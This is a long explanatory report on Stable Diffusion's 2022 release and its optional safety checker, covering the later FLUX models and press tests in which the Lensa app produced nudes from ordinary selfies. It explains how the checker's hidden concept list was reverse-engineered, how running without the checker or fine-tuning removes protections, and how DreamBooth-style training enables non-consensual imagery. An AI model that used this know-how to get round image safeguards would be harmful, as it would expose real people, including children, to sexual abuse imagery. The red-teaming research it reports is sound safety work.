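# Image generators without safety filters: Stable Diffusion and the services built on it

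## How Stable Diffusion works, how it was released, and where a filter can sit

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description. The startup Stability AI released it in August 2022 together with researchers from LMU Munich and the software company Runway. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it, run it on a home computer and alter it, whereas the best-known image generators of that year ran only on their makers' servers. The developers also shipped a safety checker, a small program that compares each finished image with a list of sexual concepts and blacks out matches, but whoever runs the model can leave the checker out.

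Artists, hobbyists and app companies quickly adopted the model. So did people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, and people who make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). How much a filter can limit this misuse depends on where it sits in the system and who controls that part, both of which follow from how the model makes an image.

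### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program mixes random noise, like the static on an old television, into a picture, and a neural network estimates what noise was added. The program repeats this with an enormous number of pictures, adding anything from a faint speckle to enough noise to hide the picture completely. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of what the network estimates to be noise, and feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network. The script that the developers published repeats this step 50 times by default. The final image resembles the pictures in the training collection, usually without copying any one of them.

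Doing this for every pixel is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest earlier diffusion models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor. They proposed a faster method, in which a second network, the autoencoder, first compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers. Diffusion runs on this grid, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. Stable Diffusion reduces a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a 48th of the size.

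Rombach and his co-authors wanted to open the technique to people without large computers, and they succeeded. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised images within a few seconds on a consumer graphics card. If a model can run only in a data centre, its users depend on a service and have to follow its rules. People who run the model on their own gaming computers avoid those rules.

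The written description, or prompt, enters at every step. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, and connections called cross-attention layers let each region of the half-finished image draw on the words that bear on it. Training then lowers a single quantity:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the compressed picture at noise level $t$, $y$ is the caption, $\tau$ is the text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. $L$ is the average squared difference between the real noise and the estimate. The formula applies equally to a nude and a landscape, with no term for whether a picture is acceptable, so the network gets better at producing whatever the collection contains.

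During part of the training, the developers also withheld a tenth of the captions so that the network would learn to estimate noise without any text. When someone generates an image, the program estimates the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference so that the image matches the prompt more closely.

### CLIP: pictures and words in one space

The developers took the text encoder, already trained, from CLIP, a system OpenAI had published the year before. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts and trained two networks together. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Both lists have the same length, so each marks a direction in one shared space.

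Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch allows about a billion pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are correct. Training moves the correct pairs closer together and all the others further apart. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. After training, a photograph of a dog is closer to the word "dog" than to the word "cat", and a program can sort pictures by any typed description. Closeness in this space reflects what tended to appear together on the web, so it is a rough measure of likeness that includes the web's associations.

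CLIP has three roles in Stable Diffusion. Its text encoder processes the prompt. A CLIP-based model scored candidate training pictures for beauty, and the developers kept those with high scores. The safety checker uses CLIP's image encoder to measure how similar a finished picture is to the concepts on the checker's list.

### Weights, and how people change them

What a network learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the result as "a single file" of a few gigabytes. CompVis, the Munich research group, estimated in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that training took 150,000 hours of processor time, but copying the file takes minutes. The file has no entry for nudity that an engineer could delete, because what the network can draw is spread across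 all the weights. The safety checker is a separate program with its own weights, and the model runs just as well without it.

People who have the weights can also train them further, which is called fine-tuning. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and continues the training on photographs of cows. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or a million numbers, LoRA writes the correction as the product of two narrow tables, say 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which hold 16,000 numbers between them. The two tables are saved in a small file that people can share and attach to their own copy of the model.

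DreamBooth fine-tunes an image generator on a single subject, such as a dog, a handbag or a person. It uses a handful of photographs to tie a made-up word to that subject, which the model can then place in new scenes. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, date DreamBooth's release to September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's, and regard it as a turning point. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion had mostly affected celebrities, but DreamBooth needed only pictures from a social media account or a school yearbook, so almost anybody could become a target.

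Image editing needs no further training. The program can start from an existing photograph with some noise mixed in, instead of from pure noise, or it can redo one region of a photograph and leave the rest alone, which is called inpainting. Picture editors use inpainting to remove passers-by. Nudification apps use the same general ability to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

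To generate NCII, a model must therefore be able to both produce sexual content and depict an identifiable person, as Hawkins and his co-authors point out. A safeguard can target either ability, and fine-tuning can add whichever one the original model lacks.

### Twelve days in August 2022

Stability AI opened the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), just over a thousand researchers got access, and they had to agree to use the weights only for research and not to pass them on. Meanwhile, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Within the week the company also had a public website, DreamStudio, where anyone could type a prompt. The site had a filter that blocked sexual and violent prompts, but the downloadable version of the same model would have no such restrictions,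 according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022).

The public release followed on 22 August. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the safety checker was added to the code three days earlier. The checker's weights appear in the version 1.4 files (CompVis, 2022) on 20 August. Researchers who downloaded the model in the first week of the staged release therefore received it without a checker. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, a copy also reportedly leaked to an anonymous message board before the public release, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it.

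Stability AI described the checker as a classifier, on by default, that would remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user", with parameters that could "be readily adjusted". This describes a convenience for the user, who might be embarrassed by an unexpected nude, and leaves out the person in the picture. A later addition to the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, went somewhat further and called running the model with the checker its "intended use", but nothing technical required the two to be run together.

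The other safeguard was a licence. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced the research-only terms with a licence that allows commercial use but forbids certain purposes. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, or defame or harass people. The list doesn't mention sexual images of adults made without their consent, which would have to fall under the bans on harassment or breaking the law. CompVis' model card comes closer to covering such images, because its examples of misuse include impersonating people without their consent. It also lists sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it", which protects viewers rather than the people depicted.

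Anyone who passes the model on, or offers it as an online service, must bind their own users to the same restrictions. A licence of this kind can be enforced to some extent against an identifiable company. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable against an anonymous person who has downloaded the file, and there is no obvious way to enforce them. Esser also advised against using the weights in products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". That warning was available to every company that later built on the model, including the one behind the portrait app Lensa.

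### DALL·E 2: the same technique behind a service

In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison described what set Stable Diffusion apart from OpenAI's rival DALL·E: "they released the whole thing". OpenAI kept the weights of DALL·E 2 on its own servers throughout and widened access in stages. It showed the model to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022, began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list in May, as it announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and opened a wider beta in July.

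The safeguards began with the training data, which OpenAI filtered using classifiers for sexual and violent pictures. It set the classifiers to catch as much as possible, and they discarded about 5% of the collection, most of it harmless. OpenAI reasoned that it could always teach a model more later, whereas "it's much harder to make the model forget". To check the effect, it trained one copy of an earlier model, GLIDE, on the filtered collection and another on the full collection. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, but it also produced almost only men when asked for a chief executive. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so OpenAI had to give some of the remaining pictures extra weight to correct the balance.

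OpenAI also placed safeguards outside the model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the service screened prompts and uploaded photographs, combined automated with human monitoring, and blocked photorealistic faces of real people. Kamachee and colleagues also list a filter on finished images, registration with a verified email address, and suspension of suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards. Even so, Kamachee's team know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make NCII of particular people, while communities devoted to such images formed around Stable Diffusion within months. Only OpenAI has the logs that could show whether DALL·E 2 was used this way. Because the company applied all its safeguards at once, comparing the two systems cannot show which ones were effective.

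OpenAI warned in a risk document for the DALL·E 2 preview, quoted in an AI Incident Database article, that merely demonstrating the technology could spur others to invest in it. Four months later, Stability AI credited DALL·E 2 in its announcement as one of its sources of insight.

The layered approach is still in use. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test on 3,112 images generated from prompts designed to provoke violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. The prompt filter alone caught 77.2% of those, the output filter alone caught 87.3%, and together they caught 96.1%, leaving 27 images. The prompt filter stopped 60 images that the output filter would have missed, which shows why a service would use both. In a second mode, where a reasoning model first tries to turn a bad request into a harmless one, 6.7% of images broke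 the rules, compared with 22.0% in the first mode, but the two filters together missed 12.5% of those. OpenAI was testing its own system with its own grader, and the figures combine sexual content with violence and all other violations, so they give no rate for sexual deepfakes.

### Who controls what once the weights are public

Up to five parties can be involved in producing an image. The developer trains the model. The host offers it for download, as Hugging Face did for Stable Diffusion. A modifier fine-tunes it and often uploads the new version to a host, where others can download it and modify it further. The deployer runs some version as a public service, and the user types the prompt. OpenAI fills all of these roles except the user's. For Stable Diffusion, different people filled them, and a user with a decent graphics card can run the model without a deployer.

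Kamachee and colleagues, who describe this chain for the video generators of 2025, note that it has few developers and hosts but a great many users. They conclude that developers and hosts are the bottlenecks where precautions would matter most. But a developer controls a model only until the first download, which weakens their argument.

| Place for a safeguard | What happens there | Who controls it once the weights are public |
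|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes unwanted images before training | The developer, before release; modifiers can later train the content back in |
| Weights | The developer alters the trained model so that it no longer produces certain content (concept erasure) | The developer, before release; afterwards anyone with a copy |
| Prompt | A prompt filter refuses the request | The deployer on a service; the user on a private computer |
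| Output | An output filter, such as the safety checker, withholds the finished image | The deployer on a service; the user on a private computer |
| Account or platform rules | A service suspends users; a host removes models | The service over its accounts and the host over its site; nobody over copies already downloaded |

On a home computer, the safeguards in the last three rows work only if the user wants them. But training-data filtering and concept erasure change the model file itself, so every copy has the changes and undoing them takes work. How much work is an empirical question. Hawkins and his co-authors think fine-tuning is effective enough that developers of open models can hardly prevent deepfakes altogether.

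Releasing a better-protected version does not take the older ones out of use. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review for parents and schools, notes that users could remove the protections in the July 2023 version or avoid them by staying with an older release. Version 1.5, from the same 2022 generation as the original release, still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and his colleagues checked for work they published in 2025.

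### Four meanings of "unfiltered"

People call an image generator "unfiltered" for at least four different reasons.

They may mean that a particular installation is running no output filter. Two people can run Stable Diffusion 1.4 with identical weights, one with the safety checker and the other without it.

They may mean that the training data held explicit images, which is true of every copy of the base model. CompVis acknowledged that LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, "contains adult material". The developers filtered the collection by image size, likely watermarks and estimated beauty, but their description of the training lists no filter for nudity.

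In other cases, somebody has fine-tuned the model towards explicit content. The word then describes the fine-tuned version, not the original, whose developer may have filtered the data carefully.

The word can also refer to an organisation, either a host that accepts any upload or a service that accepts any request. Such a service might run an ordinary model.

One of these conditions often holds without the others. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its safety checker on has an output filter, but its training data included explicit images. A website can apply strict prompt rules to a model fine-tuned for pornography, and a careless app developer can remove every check from a model trained without nude images. The published code shows whether a checker runs by default, but finding out whether a given app kept it requires testing the app. The training data shows what the base model could have learned,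 and the models a host leaves online show how it moderates.

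## What the code shows: the safety checker shipped with Stable Diffusion

The safety checker's rules take up a few dozen lines of published code, so anyone who reads Python can see what happens to a picture. The list of things it looks for was harder to read because the developers published it only as rows of numbers. In October 2022, Rando and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, explained the rules and worked out nearly all of the list. The code doesn't show how often the checker is wrong, which takes experiments to measure, or how many people ever ran it.

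### From a finished picture to a verdict

The checker runs after the image is generated and doesn't receive the prompt. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The checker's file contains 17 vectors of the same length, which CLIP's text encoder produced from words and short phrases for things the developers wanted to block. Because CLIP maps images and text into the same space, the checker can compare them directly.

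The measure is cosine similarity, the same one that CLIP's training used. For a picture's vector $v$ and a concept's vector $c$, it is

$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom cancels out the vectors' lengths, so only the angle between them affects the result.

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22 on a scale that ends at 1. These values are low. A similarity of 0.20 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees between the picture's vector and the concept's, just 12 degrees short of a right angle. CLIP seldom scores a picture and a text much higher than that, even when the text describes the picture well. The gap between a match and a mismatch is therefore narrow, and the exact threshold matters a lot. The developers set these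 values by hand, according to the note that Hugging Face added to the model's documentation.

For each concept, the program subtracts the threshold from the similarity. If any result is above zero, the program replaces the whole picture with a black rectangle. It doesn't add the results together, so a picture just below all 17 thresholds passes.

Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* reproduces the code, including the message that accompanies the black rectangle, which warns of possible "NSFW" ("not safe for work") content and advises the user to try again. This advice suits someone whose harmless landscape was blocked, but someone trying to make a nude of a classmate gets it too. The checker doesn't count blocked pictures, though a count might help to tell these two users apart. A hosted service can suspend an account after repeated attempts, but when the program runs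 on a home computer, there is no operator to receive a report.

### Stricter tests for pictures of children

Before it runs the 17 tests, the program compares the picture with three further vectors, which the code calls "special care" concepts. All three describe young children. A match with one of them does not black out the picture, since most pictures of children are harmless. It makes the tests that follow slightly stricter, by adding 0.01 to every score:

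$$s_i=\cos(v,c_i)-t_i+a$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector of concept $i$, $t_i$ is its threshold, and $a$ is normally 0 but rises to 0.01 after a special-care match. The program blocks the picture if any $s_i$ is above zero.

For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20 (invented numbers) scores 0.195 − 0.20 = −0.005 and passes. If it also matches a special-care concept, its score rises to 0.005 and the user sees a black rectangle. A picture with a similarity of 0.185 would pass in both cases.

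In terms of angles, the stricter test moves the line by a little over half a degree. Whether that matters much depends on how many pictures fall into the narrow band, which the code can't show. The extra strictness also depends on CLIP recognising that the picture shows a child in the first place. Rando and colleagues thought the two-stage design sensible in principle and this version of it simplistic. (The summary of the procedure in their appendix has the values 0 and 0.01 the wrong way round. The code that Boykis reproduces leaves no doubt about which is which.)

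A deployer could have made the whole checker stricter in the same way. According to a comment in the code, a higher starting value for $a$ gives a stronger filter, "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". The developers left it at zero. The makers of an app for schoolchildren might reasonably have chosen a higher value if they had known what the checker was designed to detect.

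### Seventeen sexual concepts and nothing else

To identify the concepts the safety checker blocks, Rando and colleagues borrowed a method for guessing weak passwords. They ran thousands of common and offensive English words through the text encoder the developers had used and looked for vectors identical to the stored ones. This took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone can rent cheaply. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and made close guesses at the other two.

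After the researchers published, someone pointed them to a plain-text version of the list. It was in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind the training collection, with no link from Stable Diffusion and no explanation of its purpose. The list confirmed the 15 matches and supplied the missing terms. One of these concerned nude children. The researchers had guessed a phrase for nude people in general, so even their careful analysis had missed that the checker tested directly for nude children. The LAION list also had five special-care concepts, and the researchers could not find out why Stable Diffusion uses only three of them.

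All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, not violence or gore. When the researchers generated violent pictures, including some of children, the checker did not block them. The special-care step made no difference, because it can only tighten the sexual tests.

The checker also doesn't test who is in the picture. Rando and colleagues easily made realistic images of well-known people in absurd situations, at a time when OpenAI prohibited such images on DALL·E. The checker treats a nude of a recognisable woman the same as a nude of somebody who doesn't exist, and is meant to block both, so it protects real people from NCII only as a by-product of blocking all nudity. An illustrator who removes the checker to draw invented nudes therefore also removes the only output filter against sexual pictures of real people.

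### Mistakes in both directions

Rando and colleagues found that the checker missed some explicit images of the kind it was built to block. They did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of the 15 results, although none was explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". All the blocked pictures had crossed the threshold for the general "NSFW" concept. Something in the web text that CLIP was trained on had evidently led it to associate Trump with that label.

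Fifteen pictures from one prompt are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers didn't offer one. The contrast with the other four subjects is more informative than the count, because it suggests that the error depends on who is depicted and that a deployer would not find it by testing the checker on pictures of people in general.

The checker also gave odd results for some abstract images shared by a Twitter user, matching them with both a nudity concept and a special-care concept. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, got a black rectangle instead of a picture of dolphins for a blog post. The program's message did not name the concept that the dolphins had supposedly matched, so there was no way to tell from it what had gone wrong.

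One research team developed Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers Stable Diffusion away from nudity, violence and other unwanted content while it generates a picture. To count the bad pictures that remained, the team combined two other image classifiers, having rejected the built-in checker because of its high rate of false positives. One of these classifiers also flagged a fair number of harmless pictures, so the problem wasn't unique to Stable Diffusion's checker. The team still considered the checker good enough for warning users and holding back doubtful pictures. That seems right, since a false alarm only deprives an app's user of one picture but makes an experiment's measurements less accurate.

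### The argument over the hidden list

The developers gave two different reasons for hiding the concepts. When Rando and colleagues told them about the findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In the model's documentation, they wrote that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

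Sparing people a list of crude words is a reasonable aim, but the developers could have met it with a content warning, or with one sentence stating that the checker covers only nudity and sex. Secrecy also did little to prevent reverse-engineering, which took about a minute of computing. It is hard to see whom it was supposed to stop, since people who want explicit pictures and run the model at home can run it without the checker. Secrecy is more useful on a hosted service, where users can neither see nor remove the filter and have to probe it from outside, but Stable Diffusion's code, thresholds and concept vectors were all in the public download.

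The secrecy mainly hindered deployers who wanted to use the checker properly. A company putting Stable Diffusion into an app could not learn from the documentation that the checker did not cover violence, so it had no particular reason to add a second filter for violence. In the Hugging Face discussion of the documentation note, one user asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detects besides nudity, explaining that some people want to be sure certain things are never generated and others want to know if the filter is hiding too much. The thread ends with someone asking two colleagues whether they could add more information.

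In September 2022, the safety checker had no model card, the standard description that accompanies a published model. CompVis' later *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives the checker's purpose as identifying NSFW images, but its entries for developer, description and licence read "More information needed".

Rando and colleagues presented their work at a machine learning safety workshop that winter. They appealed to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Software companies publish known weaknesses in their products so that others can protect themselves, and the researchers wanted AI developers to do the same for safety filters and provide a contact address for reporting new weaknesses. They also worried that a hidden list of blocked concepts could conceal censorship, and they made the same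 complaint about OpenAI, which had described its DALL·E filter in general terms without publishing such a list.

The researchers clearly had the stronger case for publishing the checker's weaknesses. Publishing a weakness can also help people exploit it, which matters somewhat for a hosted service but very little for Stable Diffusion, because people who want to avoid its checker can leave it out.

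### Why a check outside the weights is optional

The checker runs after the decoder has produced the finished picture, and it sends nothing back to the earlier steps. Whoever runs the model, either a website's deployer or a user on a home computer, can therefore leave it out. A better checker, with a longer list, better thresholds and full documentation, would make the website safer but would not change what the home user can generate.

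Keeping the checker separate from the model also has advantages. A deployer can tighten it, replace it or add a second one after it without retraining anything. Other projects can reuse it, and attaching such a filter to a new model is about as easy as leaving it out of Stable Diffusion. A file called *safety checker*, from a demonstration of another image model on Hugging Face, contains the same tests with the same adjustment of 0.01.

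### What ships with the open models of 2025 and 2026

Robin Rombach, the first author of the latent diffusion paper, went on to co-found and run Black Forest Labs, whose FLUX models are among the leading open-weight image generators. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company acknowledges that others can run its models without its oversight or suitable safeguards, sometimes on consumer hardware, and that it cannot recall every copy if someone discovers a weakness after release.

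Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 models, which began to appear in November 2025, come with more filtering than Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker, which looked only at the output. According to *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the model card for one of the smaller versions, the accompanying code includes filters for NSFW and "protected" content in both inputs and outputs.

The versions with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) have a non-commercial licence that requires filters or manual review. The versions with 4 billion have the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence without rules about content, and the company only encourages filters for them. The smaller model's card lists NCII as a forbidden use, but it also includes a statement that nothing on the card restricts or modifies the licence, so the ban has little legal force of its own. Hugging Face counted 229,349 downloads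 of this version in a month.

The short example program on the same card generates and saves a picture without calling a filter, so anyone who starts from it has to add one. This default is weaker than the one in 2022, when the published code ran the checker unless someone removed it.

The stricter licence, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, explicitly bans generating non-consensual intimate images, which Stable Diffusion's licence did not. It also forbids users to remove the company's protections. Users must either maintain content filters or ensure that pictures "undergo review" for unlawful content before displaying or sharing them. The licence does not set a standard for the review or specify who should do it, so people working alone can apparently review their own pictures. The company supplies its filters "as is", and users who fail to run a required filter must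 compensate the company for any claim that results. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* give businesses that run the larger [dev] models themselves the same choice between filtering and review.

The company can enforce this to some extent. To download the largest of the open models, people must share their contact information and accept the licence and usage policy, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*. In a passage quoted by rStableDiffusion in *Flux 2 character consistency is so damn good!*, the model card also warns that the company may approach "known deployers" at random to verify that they have filters or reviewers. Spot checks could work on a business with a public website. They won't find someone who has never told the company how they use the model, and the download form does nothing about copies that people share with each other.

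The company has much more control on its own servers. NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, a model card for an image editor from 2025, describes the filters on the hosted version. Hive, a specialist firm, supplies the CSAM and NCII filters, which businesses that build on the service cannot adjust or remove. They can adjust some others, such as the gore filter. The openly downloadable version came with a non-commercial licence, but the company has no comparable control over copies running on other people's computers.

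That is a good reason to put some of the protection into the weights. Black Forest Labs removes pornographic pictures and known CSAM from the training data, then fine-tunes the model to suppress any such images it can still produce. It paid the testing firm Cinder to try about 3,800 prompts on its own and rival models, with human labellers judging the results, and used the test to decide on its own releases. The five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The published comparison gives failure rates relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so it ranks the models without showing how often any of them fails. The company expects its models' protection to survive fine-tuning better than others', but the test did not directly measure this, and fine-tuning is what a determined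 abuser would try. For the remaining failures, the company relies on moderation by deployers, who must choose to run the filters.

Hosts also pass this responsibility to users. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* tells users of the small FLUX.2 model to set up their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls, and refers them to a separate NVIDIA guardrail model.

The filters have improved a good deal since 2022. lucataco's *flux-content-filter*, a hosted version of the FLUX filter, checks for public figures and copyright problems, which Stable Diffusion's checker did not. It uses Pixtral, a model with 12 billion parameters that can interpret pictures and text together. That makes the filter three times as large as the smallest FLUX.2 image generators, which is a problem for anyone short of memory. Checking for public figures mainly helps people famous enough for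 a model to recognise. A filter of this kind has no obvious way to identify somebody's colleague or classmate, so their protection still depends on blocking nudity in general.

A newer type of filter would have avoided much of the dispute over the hidden list. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier for text and images that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. Deployers write their rules in plain language, as a question about the content, and the classifier returns a score. They can change the rules without retraining the model, and can publish them for others to read and criticise. The model has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small app company can afford.

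Image generators have also been getting easier to run at home. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released on 15 October, has 5.6 billion parameters and works on some graphics cards with only 8 gigabytes of memory. It can edit photographs and combine up to ten reference images, and the company recommends it for editing on ordinary laptops. By the company's ratings, it beats larger open-weight rivals such as Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2. It has a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, and includes a base version meant for fine-tuning. In late November 2026, Black Forest Labs still offered the FLUX.2 weights alongside it, including the 4-billion-parameter model for which filters are only recommended.

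## Journalists' tests of Lensa in December 2022

The photo-editing app Lensa drew public attention to whether companies that built products on Stable Diffusion kept its safety checker. Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, is a company of about 90 people run from Cyprus. In late November 2022, it began selling "Magic Avatars", portraits of the user as an astronaut, a fairy princess or an anime character. According to NPR's *A rocky past haunts the mysterious company behind the Lensa AI photo app* (2023), people downloaded the app more than 20 million times. Dozens of users, most of them women, soon complained that they had uploaded ordinary selfies and received nudes.

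Lensa ran on Prisma's servers, where outsiders could not inspect it, so reporters tested it as customers. They uploaded photographs, paid for a batch of portraits and examined the results.

### A separate model for every customer

Users chose "male", "female" or "other", uploaded 10 to 20 photographs and paid $3.99 for 50 portraits, $5.99 for 100 or $7.99 for 200. Prisma Labs explains the next steps in its FAQ. Lensa further trained a copy of Stable Diffusion on the user's photographs so that it could generate portraits of that person. The company doesn't name its technique, but it resembles DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a single subject. Training took about ten minutes and 120 million billion arithmetic operations, or roughly 200 trillion a second, which one high-end data-centre processor of the time could perform. After generating the portraits, Lensa deleted the copy and the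 photographs. Users who wanted a second batch had to upload photographs again and wait for a new copy to be trained.

One insider told NPR that a pack of avatars cost the company about 50 cents to process. Another estimate from inside the company was that computing took half the revenue, which would mean the cheapest pack cost about two dollars to process. By either estimate, making a model that could draw a particular person had become very cheap.

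Lensa, rather than its users, supplied the prompts, which came in ten styles. Built In's *Lensa's AI-Generated Photos Are Taking Social Media by Storm* lists them as fantasy, fairy princess, focus, pop, stylish, anime, light, kawaii (Japanese for "cute"), iridescent and cosmic. A pack of 100 contained ten variations of each style, according to The List's *Everything You Should Know About The Viral AI Photo Trend*. Customers could therefore influence the result only through their photographs and their choice of gender. None of them had typed a request for a nude, and a filter on users' prompts would have had nothing to check.

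Lensa's upload rules were "no nudes" and "no kids, adults only", and users had to tick a box confirming that they were at least 18. In *Ask these questions before you make your Lensa Magic Avatars*, Lance Ulanoff describes replacing several selfies that Lensa had rejected without giving a reason. He saw no warning against uploading pictures of other people without their permission. People did order portraits of others, including Ulanoff's son, who had bought a batch of his girlfriend.

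### Nudes from ordinary photographs

MIT Technology Review's *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me* (2022) gives the most precise count. Of the 100 avatars that the reporter, Melissa Heikkilä, generated of herself, 16 were topless and another 14 put her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and a colleague with Chinese heritage got similar results. A white colleague got far fewer sexualised pictures, with only a couple of nudes.

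Heikkilä also told the app that she was male. It then mostly showed her clothed and in neutral poses, several times in a white coat that might have been a chef's or a doctor's. It still produced some female nudes. She gives no count for the male setting, so it isn't clear how much it helped, but she found the contrast obvious. She could also recognise herself in these pictures, unlike in the others.

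Other women described similar results. Sarah White, a technology executive, told the Wall Street Journal that she had bought three batches of portraits, 350 in all, to find out why the app kept sexualising her (Sara Ashley O'Brien, *'Magic' AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm*, 2022). She uploaded different photographs each time and used only pictures of her face for one batch. Some of the portraits were fully topless, although she was clothed in every photograph she uploaded.

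BuzzFeed News reporter Kelsey Weekman uploaded only photographs of herself from the shoulders up. According to The List, 7 of the 50 portraits she received gave her an exaggerated figure, both curvier and thinner than her own. Photographs like these contain almost no information about the body, so the model has to fill it in from its earlier training and Lensa's prompts. Her photographs are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

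The Guardian tested Lensa with photographs of famous feminists. According to Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that summarised the test, Lensa gave the congresswoman Shirley Chisholm a wasp waist and depicted the aviator Amelia Earhart naked. These examples don't show how often Lensa produces such images, but they can't be blamed on women uploading provocative selfies.

### Childhood photographs and faked nudes

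Two reporters deliberately broke Lensa's rules. One was Olivia Snow, a research fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles. Lensa had already generated nudes from photographs of her at academic conferences when she uploaded pictures from her childhood and adolescence for an article in Wired. Jezebel reports that the results included sexualised and nude images combining a childlike face with an adult body.

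Prisma replied that Snow had "explicitly and intentionally violated" its terms of use, according to Polygon's *Lensa's viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022). She had, but the reply does not address how easily someone with worse motives could have done the same. Lensa accepted the photographs of a child, trained a model on them and delivered the resulting images, so neither its screening of uploads nor any check on the output had stopped them.

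TechCrunch ran the only test that included a comparison, described in *Avatars Gone Wild*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A reporter first uploaded 15 ordinary photographs of a well-known actor and got harmless portraits. The reporter then uploaded the same photographs along with a few faked topless pictures of the actor, and 11 of the 100 resulting portraits were topless. The added pictures are the likely cause because, according to *Avatars Gone Wild*, they were the only difference between the two uploads.

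The result is consistent with how fine-tuning works. Lensa's training step was meant to teach the model a face, but the model learned from everything in the photographs, including a body that wasn't the actor's. The harmless first batch shows that ordinary photographs did not always lead to nudes. However, Lensa retrained a separate copy of the model for each order, and the reporter placed only one order of each kind. Repeating both orders a few times would have shown how much the results varied by chance.

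### How far 16 in 100 can be stretched

If Heikkilä's portraits were independent draws, like coin tosses, 16 topless pictures in 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 24% for the true rate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of such a test.

But the portraits weren't independent. They came from the same retrained copy and, in a standard pack, from ten styles with ten variations each. If the "fairy princess" prompt tended to produce nudes, several of its ten variations would probably be nude together. Statisticians allow for such clusters by working out how many independent pictures the batch is worth:

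$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

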